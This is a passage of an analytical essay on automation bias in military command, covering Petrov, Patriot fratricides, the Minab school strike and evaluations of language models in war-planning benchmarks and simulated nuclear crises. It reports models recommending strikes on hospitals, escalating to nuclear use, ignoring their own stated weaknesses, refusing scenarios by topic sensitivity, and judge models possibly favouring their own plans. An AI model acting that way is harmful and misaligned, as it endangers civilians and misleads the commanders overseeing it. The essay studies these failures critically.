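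He gave his reasons years later, mainly to David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 and to the BBC in 2013:

- Nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.
- The warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- The alarm had passed nearly 30 stages of checking, and he doubted that a real one could have done so under those conditions.
- Operators who watched for missiles by other means had seen none, and ground radars did not detect any either.

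The radars' failure to detect any missiles should have carried little weight at first, because they could not detect a missile until it had risen above their horizon. The small number of missiles reported was a much stronger reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose the chance of an American attack that year was one in 100, and the new system would produce one serious false alarm a year. Before anyone counted the missiles, a false alarm was then 100 times as likely as an attack. If one attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but one false alarm in five would show so few, the count raises that ratio to 1,000 to one.

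Petrov was much less sure than that, and told the BBC the odds were 50-50. His argument also depended on how an enemy would behave. Soviet planners feared a sudden strike on their leaders, which might need only a few missiles, and an attacker who knew how Petrov reasoned could have sent five.

Petrov's decision may have mattered less than the popular story suggests. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would have waited for confirmation from other sources before launching. Petrov also gave his reasons from memory, long after he knew he had been right.

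### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, missiles from another battery hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

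A British board of inquiry examined the first case. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's. The computer's criteria were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery was operating alone, without the wider picture of the air battle, and its crew had about a minute to decide.

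According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The board thought if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming for them, so waiting seemed far more dangerous than it was.

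In the second case, it is hard to find a moment when anyone decided to fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the event in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. They were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready. Anyone who doubted the report had to act before the order, because the launch needed no further approval.

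In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had stopped eight of nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and probably the ninth. Over the period of those attacks, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine true ones. Crews that trusted every alarm would then have been wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the system had made no such mistake on 99.99% of sorties.

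### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though other counts differ somewhat. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in September.

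The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. But the American database that planners draw targets from still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry.

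The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a 2019 picture should have shown the walls and the pitch. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or too poor to show them, or nobody looked closely.

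The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for such a large opening attack had left less time to finalise targets. Much of the work of preparing target lists used to take hours, but staff did it in several minutes with the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and helps a headquarters manage operations, from choosing targets to directing forces. Some people at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

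If the officials are right, the staff at Central Command made a different mistake from the Patriot crew, who, like Petrov, had to decide whether to believe an alarm. The staff had an entry that looked like hundreds of others, and they seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that it was correct. Suppose that 20 entries in a list of 1,000 targets are out of date. A checker that catches 80 per cent of them would leave four, so an entry without a warning would be wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time. Without a checker, the figure is 2 per cent, but staff who believe there is one will act as if it were 0.4 per cent.

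The Los Angeles Times reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the site. Such reviews were customary but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed the school. They would also have needed more people, since one person spending 20 minutes on each target would take about 42 eight-hour days to check 1,000.

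Most of this comes from anonymous sources. They include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who were well placed to know but may also have had reasons to spread the blame. Outsiders can check the satellite images, but not yet the 2019 remark, the expectations about Maven or how many minutes it took to prepare the lists.

None of the reports shows that software chose the school. In Bloomberg's account, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and the site later "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, which could mean that a program ranked it highly or that a person picked it. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* states there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. Neither that statement nor Palantir's denial rules out the possibility that people trusted Maven for something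 it does not do, because software can encourage such trust even when it works as designed.

The only official findings so far come from a UN fact-finding mission. On 17 September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It found that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

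Unlike Bloomberg, the mission says that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. If so, the old database entry was not the only basis for the target, and Maven may have played a smaller part than the headlines suggest.

The Pentagon's report might settle this. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources saying that leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the finished inquiry until after the elections. News coverage up to early December does not mention its release. The Ukrainian outlet Focus's *Провал розвідки і технологій* relays a comment from one official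 involved, who said that the Pentagon had been confident in its intelligence and that Minab had shown one should never be too sure.

### Why famous cases cannot measure the value of doubt

People remember cases like Petrov's because of how they ended, and equally sensible reasoning can lead to a different ending, so his story may not show that officers should doubt machines more. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators at Opana in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft, which was the first wave of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler knew that American bombers were due from California, assumed that these were the bombers and told the operators not to worry.

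| | The person believed the machine | The person did not |
|---|---|---|
| The machine was right | Patriot crews who fired at Iraqi missiles | Tyler at Opana |
| The machine was wrong | The crew that shot down the Tornado | Petrov |

Measuring how often doubt helps would require counting the cases in each of the four cells. The top left cell, where a correct warning leads to a correct response, probably contains by far the most cases and gets the least attention, because nobody holds inquiries into them.

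Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An officer who rejects a tenth of them at random will, on average, stop five bad ones and 95 good ones. A second officer also rejects 95 good ones but stops 40 bad ones. The first officer's rejections do more good than harm only if accepting a bad recommendation is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. For the second officer, the threshold is about 2.4 times. A headquarters needs to know which kind of officer it has, but it can't tell from one correct rejection, even a famous one, because either officer could have made it. The headquarters also seldom learns what would have happened if it had followed a rejected recommendation.

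### Experiments on following advice

Experimenters know which answers are right, so they can fill all four cells. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Each participant had to identify aircraft in images as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system. The researchers described the adviser as either highly competent or less competent. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

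Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to disregard its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected how often people changed their answers. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer more likely to defer to a machine. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than teaching them, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public, whose decisions put no aircraft or pilots at risk.

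In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues made the task feel more serious by first showing participants photographs of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by air strikes. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial images, each with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot or an on-screen character then agreed or disagreed. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

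The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to little better than guessing. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen. However, the most humanlike virtual character had slightly more influence than the least humanlike.

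These reversal rates are alarming, but a trained crew might obey bad recommendations at a different rate. The researchers warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but never let them find out how often it was. Switching makes sense for people who think the robot is more accurate than they are, and many would guess that a purpose-built machine remembers symbols better than they do. The experiment shows how readily people assume an untested machine is more accurate than they are, but not what they would do after watching it fail for a month.

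Studies of serving officers have more often asked for their opinions than recorded their choices. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed officers at two US war colleges and described the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. The officers did not trust AI by default, and their trust varied with the type of decision and the degree of human oversight. Some supported adopting a system they did not trust. An officer's stated distrust may be a poor guide to what he does with a list of recommended targets when he is tired.

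Professionals in other fields make the same errors in experiments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. The pilots shut the engine down even though the other instruments showed it was healthy. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. The navy's investigators thought something similar had happened on the Vincennes, except that in the simulator the first mistake came from a machine.

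### Showing confidence and deciding first

One simple remedy designers have tried is to show the person how sure the machine is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, tested flight instructors in a simulator with a program that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who could see the program's confidence change as conditions changed stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that participants using an imperfect device for identifying friendly soldiers relied on it more appropriately when they knew how often its "unknown" responses had meant an enemy.

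Confidence displays do not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a program's help. Seeing the program's confidence in each case helped them know when to trust it, but the predictions they made with its help were no more accurate. People tended to struggle with the cases in which the program had low confidence, so their own judgement was no better than its predictions.

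Some experts rely too little on a machine's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI system's probabilities for chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their diagnoses on average. They gave its output too little weight and treated it as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image.

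The other remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. A headquarters then has an independent opinion to compare with the machine's and score later. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of making people think first, such as delaying the advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

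Deciding first also makes people attached to their answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed less often with the AI system, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They deferred less but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Deciding first doesn't guarantee independence either, since participants in both Horowitz and Kahn's study and Holbrook's had answered first and many still deferred.

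*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision. Showing people the machine's confidence did not reliably change this. Combinations did better where people alone outperformed the machine, presumably because those people could tell when to overrule it.

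A military display should therefore give the officer something he can check, as well as a score. A confidence figure would have been little use at Minab if it measured how well a building matched its database entry, because the entry was out of date. It would have been more useful to show when the last image was taken and when someone last confirmed the building's use. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to one unnamed person cited by the Los Angeles Times. That person did not say how many they missed. If staff come to rely on these checks, they could be falsely reassured again, though this time they would have some reason for their trust.

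### Whether reliance erodes skill

An officer can overrule a bad recommendation only if he can recognise one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator then gets less practice and is left with the hardest cases. Shannon Vallor extended this to moral judgement in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She argued that soldiers learn to use force responsibly by repeatedly making decisions about its use, so a military that gives those decisions to machines may stop producing people fit to supervise the machines.

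A colonel with 20 years' experience may gradually lose skill by relying on a machine's recommendations, while a lieutenant who has used them since his first day may never acquire that skill, and in 20 years he will be a colonel. The lieutenant's lack of skill would be harder to notice because he would never have performed better.

The best evidence comes from outside the armed forces. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. After years of flying with automation, the pilots could still handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual display and recognising when an instrument had failed. A commander's work is much more like these mental tasks than like handling the controls.

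Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of cases before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. However, the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

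No comparable measurement of military commanders appears to have been published. The Patriot cases are suggestive at most. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied them for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. He also blamed the crews' training, which drilled them in routine responses and did not give them the expertise to question the system, so his account does not describe crews losing a skill they had been taught.

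Some evidence suggests that the problem is manageable. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience failures of a diagnostic program during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. People can also learn from machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves by professional Go players and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after programs began to beat the best human players, partly through moves that nobody had tried before.

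Go players can study a program's choices at leisure and find out within hours who won. Commanders rarely get such feedback, so they will not learn from using the system in the same way. An armed force would have to supply the feedback itself, through exercises with known answers, planted faults and days with the system switched off.

Organisation also matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with the navy's Aegis and attributes their different records partly to how the two services trained crews and divided work between people and machines. The comparison shows that services can make these choices differently, but not how much each choice contributed, because the two systems also face different air traffic. Aegis's record also includes the Vincennes shootdown.

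Even if training can preserve skill, armed forces may not pay for it. Faster software gives them a reason to cut the staff who checked targets by hand, the same people who could teach the next generation to do it. An armed force that wants to know whether its officers are losing this skill should test them without the software now, while it still has officers who learned the work before the software arrived.

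## Testing a machine's judgement before relying on it

Armed forces also have to test the software, preferably before a headquarters depends on it. An engineer can test a radio by sending a message and checking what arrives. A plan to attack a village is harder to assess, because nobody can know how a different plan would have turned out. A test of judgement therefore has to examine how the machine dealt with missing information, as well as whether its plan looks sensible.

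### What a test should measure

The table lists five things a commander would want to know about a machine and how a tester could find out each one, using the example of the village that enemy tanks appear to be leaving.

| What to measure | How to test it | What should count against the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it asks for missing facts | Leave out whether the bridge will carry tanks, and supply the answer only on request | It plans to cross without asking |
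| Whether it discounts bad sources | Attribute the same report to a patrol, a frightened farmer and an enemy broadcast | It gives all three the same weight |
| Whether it holds back when it should | Vary the evidence that a man on a roof is directing artillery | It recommends an attack just as often on weak evidence |
| Whether its answers are stable | Repeat the case, change the order of the reports and reword unimportant details | Its recommendation changes |
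| Whether it does as well as officers | Give officers the same file, the same time and the same chance to ask questions | They do better |

These tests need control cases, in which no decisive fact is missing, or a machine can pass by asking a question every time. Suppose 50 of 100 cases lack a decisive fact. A machine that always asks will find all 50 gaps, but it will also ask 50 needless questions. A more selective machine asks in 40 of the incomplete cases and only 5 of the complete ones. It does less harm overall if missing a gap is less than 4.5 times as bad as asking a needless question. The tester has to decide beforehand how much worse a missed gap is, just as a commander has to weigh the possible losses before setting an action threshold.

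Officers should take the same test, because a machine's score means little without theirs for comparison. If a machine falls for a lure in 30 per cent of cases, that is alarming if officers do so in 10 per cent, but encouraging if they do so in 50 per cent.

### A test based on real battles

One published test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers part of this list. It gave nine language models 136 problems drawn from wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In each problem, the model commanded one side, received a description of the ground and the forces, and had to produce a detailed plan. In an example based on the fighting in N'Djamena in 2008, rebels hold a six-storey building above the army's supply road. A crowded maternity hospital stands just behind the building, close enough for falling masonry to crush its roof. The army has four tanks with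 18 shells between them.

A plan could earn up to ten points: three for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting one's own troops. The total divided by ten is the "decision quality" score. A separate score measures how often the model obeyed the law of war when a rule applied. The table gives the results from early 2026 when the models had all the facts. The decision-quality figures for DeepSeek and Llama 4 are averages calculated from the published scores for each type of terrain.

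| Model | Decision quality | Lawful decisions | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
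| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All nine models did worse in towns than in open country, and worse when one side was much stronger than the other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in towns, where a plan has to allow for civilians and protected buildings.

The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop at the front, where a unit may have no link to a data centre. They frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Developers often compress such models to make them faster. Storing Llama 3.2's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut its rate of lawful decisions from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and the model still needed about 17 seconds to answer. An armed force should therefore test the exact version it will use in the field.

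The refusals had little to do with doubt, although they look like abstention. The three commercial models at the top of the table refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues judged those equally violent and difficult. The sensitivity of the subject apparently triggered the refusals, so a commander cannot treat them as a sign that the evidence is weak.

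Five of the models could also reason in writing before answering. This raised their rate of lawful decisions by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because they wrote out the relevant rules before choosing a target. The result is compatible with the earlier finding in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models abstain less, because a model can get better at applying the rule that hospitals are protected and still guess just as often about whether anyone is inside one.

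### What happened when facts went missing

The researchers ran all the scenarios again with some sentences removed, and in another set of runs they replaced facts with conflicting reports from sources that looked credible. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the facts missing, and to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. It fell to 0.48 with 40 per cent contradicted, so conflicting reports lowered the score more than missing facts did.

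Li and colleagues call the drop between 40 and 60 per cent a collapse and attribute it to the way the models reason. When a scenario no longer described the terrain or the civilians but still gave troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers. Faced with contradictory reports, they tended to follow one account and ignore the other. The contradictions do not seem to have made them examine the reports more closely, which is the effect Clausewitz expected contradictions to have on an inexperienced officer. This is the most worrying observation in the study, but Li and colleagues do not count how often it happened.

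The scores don't measure how well a model handles missing information, because it earns no points for noticing that a fact is missing, asking for it or waiting. Suppose a model replies that it cannot choose a target until a patrol has checked the hospital, and keeps its troops under cover in the meantime. It might earn both points for protecting its troops and almost nothing else, while a confident plan based on guesswork could score higher. The instructions also required a complete plan in one reply, so a model that asked a question would have received no answer.

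A published commentary on one of the plans treats caution as a fault. In that plan, DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered soldiers at N'Djamena to identify a hostile act before firing on armed people, some of whom were children. The commentary calls this rule "paralyzing" and predicts heavy losses. That may be true of exhausted troops in a dust storm, but a test of restraint should not simply mark such a rule as wrong. The commentary also finds clear mistakes: the plan tries to frighten the rebels with a fake helicopter attack in a storm that has grounded all helicopters, and it tells soldiers to shoot at fuel cans beside the hospital.

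Any decision-maker would do worse without the facts. A hypothetical officer who reasons as well as Claude did with the full text would score 0.84 when he has every fact, and his score would fall only in proportion to the facts he loses. If each scenario states every important fact in two sentences, he loses a fact only when both are missing. When a share m of the sentences is missing at random, he therefore loses m² of the facts and scores 0.84 × (1 − m²).

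| Sentences missing | Claude Opus 4.6 | The imaginary officer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The officer's score also falls slowly and then quickly, although nothing has gone wrong with his reasoning. The close match does not prove that Claude reasoned well, because the assumption that every fact appears twice is invented. But the match does mean that the shape of the curve is not evidence that Claude's reasoning collapsed. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to give officers the same shortened texts and see how far their scores fell, since Li and colleagues report no human scores.

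The result for contradicted facts is even harder to interpret. A careful reader can notice a false troop count from a credible source only if the text also contains the true one, and even then may be unable to tell which is right. The description of the method does not make clear how often both versions were present. A better test would include clues to reliability, such as a source that had been wrong the day before, and would check whether the machine gave that source less weight.

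### Machines that mark other machines

Language models also did the marking. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each scored every plan, and the researchers averaged the three scores and took the majority ruling on legal questions. Three experts in military law had written checklists for the markers to follow, and the researchers compared machine and human rulings on 27 scenarios. Five models agreed with the experts in an average of 89 per cent of cases with the checklists and 71 per cent without them.

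That is a good argument for checklists, but the comparison used 27 scenarios, so each disagreement changes a model's result by almost four percentage points. It also covered only legal rulings. Li and colleagues publish no comparison with officers' marks for decision quality, the score that fell when facts were missing.

The three markers also marked their own plans. Epstein (2026) notes in *Thumb on the scale* that earlier research found language models tend to prefer their own text. GPT-5.4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not a marker, by only 0.02. If GPT-5.4 Pro overrated its own plans by 0.06, the average of the three marks would rise by 0.02, enough to explain the whole gap. But favouritism is a poor explanation for the drop in marks when facts were missing, because the same three models marked both versions.

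Epstein's own experiment tested how consistently machines rule on the same material. It used 378 actions from nine scripted crisis games, and each action had a fixed roll of a 20-sided die. A language model decided how difficult each action was, and the action succeeded if the roll was high enough. Epstein then had the same model rule on the actions again.

| Judge | Outcomes that changed when the judge could only adjust a rulebook's difficulty | Outcomes that changed when the judge set the difficulty alone |
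|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Totals can hide such changes. A panel of four models reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions. Of these changes, 24 turned failures into successes and 16 did the reverse, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279.

The experiment supports using checklists and gives testers a reason to publish how often their markers disagree with themselves, but it did not measure which rulings were right. It was based on one exercise and is reported in an unreviewed preprint from a project to which Epstein belongs. Epstein has not yet shown that the same holds for marking written work with a checklist.

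Epstein's experiment is the only one described here that used models from the second half of 2026, and those models judged scripted decisions instead of making their own.

### Language models in simulated crises

Marking a single plan cannot show how a machine behaves when an opponent reacts, so researchers have also had language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the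 scenario was framed. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison with experts remains valuable because most later studies lack one.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its own abilities, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action could differ, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed. The opponent then had the same problem as a real commander, since it could see the action but not whether it was intended.

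Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Nearly all of these cases were limited use on the battlefield. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so in one game. The models could also make concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did.

The models often wrote about their own weaknesses without acting on them. In one game Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions, and then carried on as before. Gemini noted that an opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat, and the opponent struck that turn.

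None of this is doubt in the sense used for commanders, because it had no effect on what the models did next. Payne required each model to assess its abilities every turn, so it would probably have mentioned some weakness whether or not that weakness affected its decision. A tester could leave out the self-assessment in half the games and see whether the models acted differently.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight games it played with a deadline, but as only one of the six sides it played in games without one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have considered it restrained. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change, but a test for military use should include both conditions.

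People might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game that kills nobody, especially if the side that is behind at the deadline loses for good. No human leaders played these games, so we cannot tell how much of the violence came from the models and how much from the rules. The results are a warning about these models, but they do not show how often one would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

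### Why changing answers are not doubt

A model that gives different answers to the same question may seem unsure. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate how strongly it favoured an invasion, from 0 to 100, in 640 short scenarios. These covered five kinds of war, each with every combination of seven factors, such as high or low support at home. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all.

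The average answer was 34.9. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by about 23. Each cost lowered it by much less, and expected civilian deaths had the smallest effect. Other models gave most weight to the same two factors, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to invade when victory was likely. As in Drinkall's simulations, the choice of model also mattered, with average scores ranging from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

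About 62 per cent of the variance in the answers shows only that the model responded, as it should, to differences in domestic support and the chance of victory. Chupilkin, however, treats the spread of the answers as a sign of the model's uncertainty. The standard deviation was 21.8 points, so the total variance was about 475. Domestic support was high in exactly half of the scenarios and raised the answer by 25.6 points, so it contributed (25.6/2)², or 164, to the variance. The chance of victory contributed another 131.

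Only differences between the 100 runs of one scenario show how the model's answers vary when the scenario stays the same, and even these differences are not doubt. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so the answers hardly vary, although the model has no more information than before.

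Suppose a model recommends pursuing the tanks in 60 of 100 runs and staying put in the other 40. The brigade commander asks once and reads one well-argued recommendation, with no sign that another run might have produced the opposite. The recommendation does not include sending a patrol or keeping a reserve. A different model might recommend waiting for a second report in all 100 runs. Its answers would not vary, but they would allow for its account of the situation being wrong.

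Tests should still look for unstable answers. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, noticed that Microsoft Copilot, which then used GPT-4 Turbo, gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day. They concluded that any military use would need extensive testing for consistency. A supplier may also change the model behind a product, so an armed force should repeat its tests after every update.

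Software can make some use of the variation. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues had a model answer a question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. The more the answers differed in meaning, the more likely the model was to be making something up. A program could run this check and pass doubtful cases to a person, so that the system as a whole acted on doubt. But the check misses mistakes that a model makes every time, as it might after reading a convincing false report. Disagreement between models can be just as uninformative. In Epstein's experiment, the spread of opinion within the panel of four did not show which rulings were fragile.

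### Officers and a language model at the US Army War College

A headquarters will normally use a language model alongside its staff, so it also needs to know how the two perform together. The Air Force's DASH trials compared machines with crews and produced favourable results. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts these results with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Such errors matter most when officers have little time to check a plan.

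The US Army War College has tested Donovan, a planning assistant from the company Scale AI, in several exercises. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan could not calculate reliably in a week-long classified war game in May 2025. When asked how long a unit would take to move, it guessed a number from its data instead of calculating it. It also reasoned poorly about geography and did not remember earlier work unless its users managed this for it. The contract paid for licences but not for improvements, so the testers' findings did not lead to a better product.

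Testers can find faults like these by asking questions with known answers, and developers can correct some by connecting the model to a calculator and a map. It is harder to test how the assistant affects the officers' thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises from July 2025, when Donovan ran on GPT-4o. In one, a team of staff officers asked it for an initial plan for a campaign in the Pacific. The players took half an hour to realise that the plan ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

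In the other exercise, army strategists on a basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But neither they nor Donovan had considered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention, until the lead facilitator pointed this out. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models, by their nature, cannot think of something their material does not suggest. One omission by a 2024 model is not enough to show that, especially as the strategists also missed Taiwan. The exercise does show that adding a machine does not guarantee a second point of view.

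Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they report no scores or comparable team without Donovan. A stronger trial would give half the teams the assistant, plant a known flaw in its first plan, and time how long each team took to produce a workable plan of its own. The college planned to use a spring 2026 war game to set standards for evaluating such systems.

### Testing where experts disagree

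A planted flaw works as a test because everyone agrees it is a flaw. But many command decisions have no agreed answer. Drinkall measured how often models attacked civilians in simulated crises, but does not claim to know what the models should have decided instead. In 2022 DARPA started a programme called In the Moment for such decisions. It began with battlefield medicine, where several casualties may need help at once and experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first.

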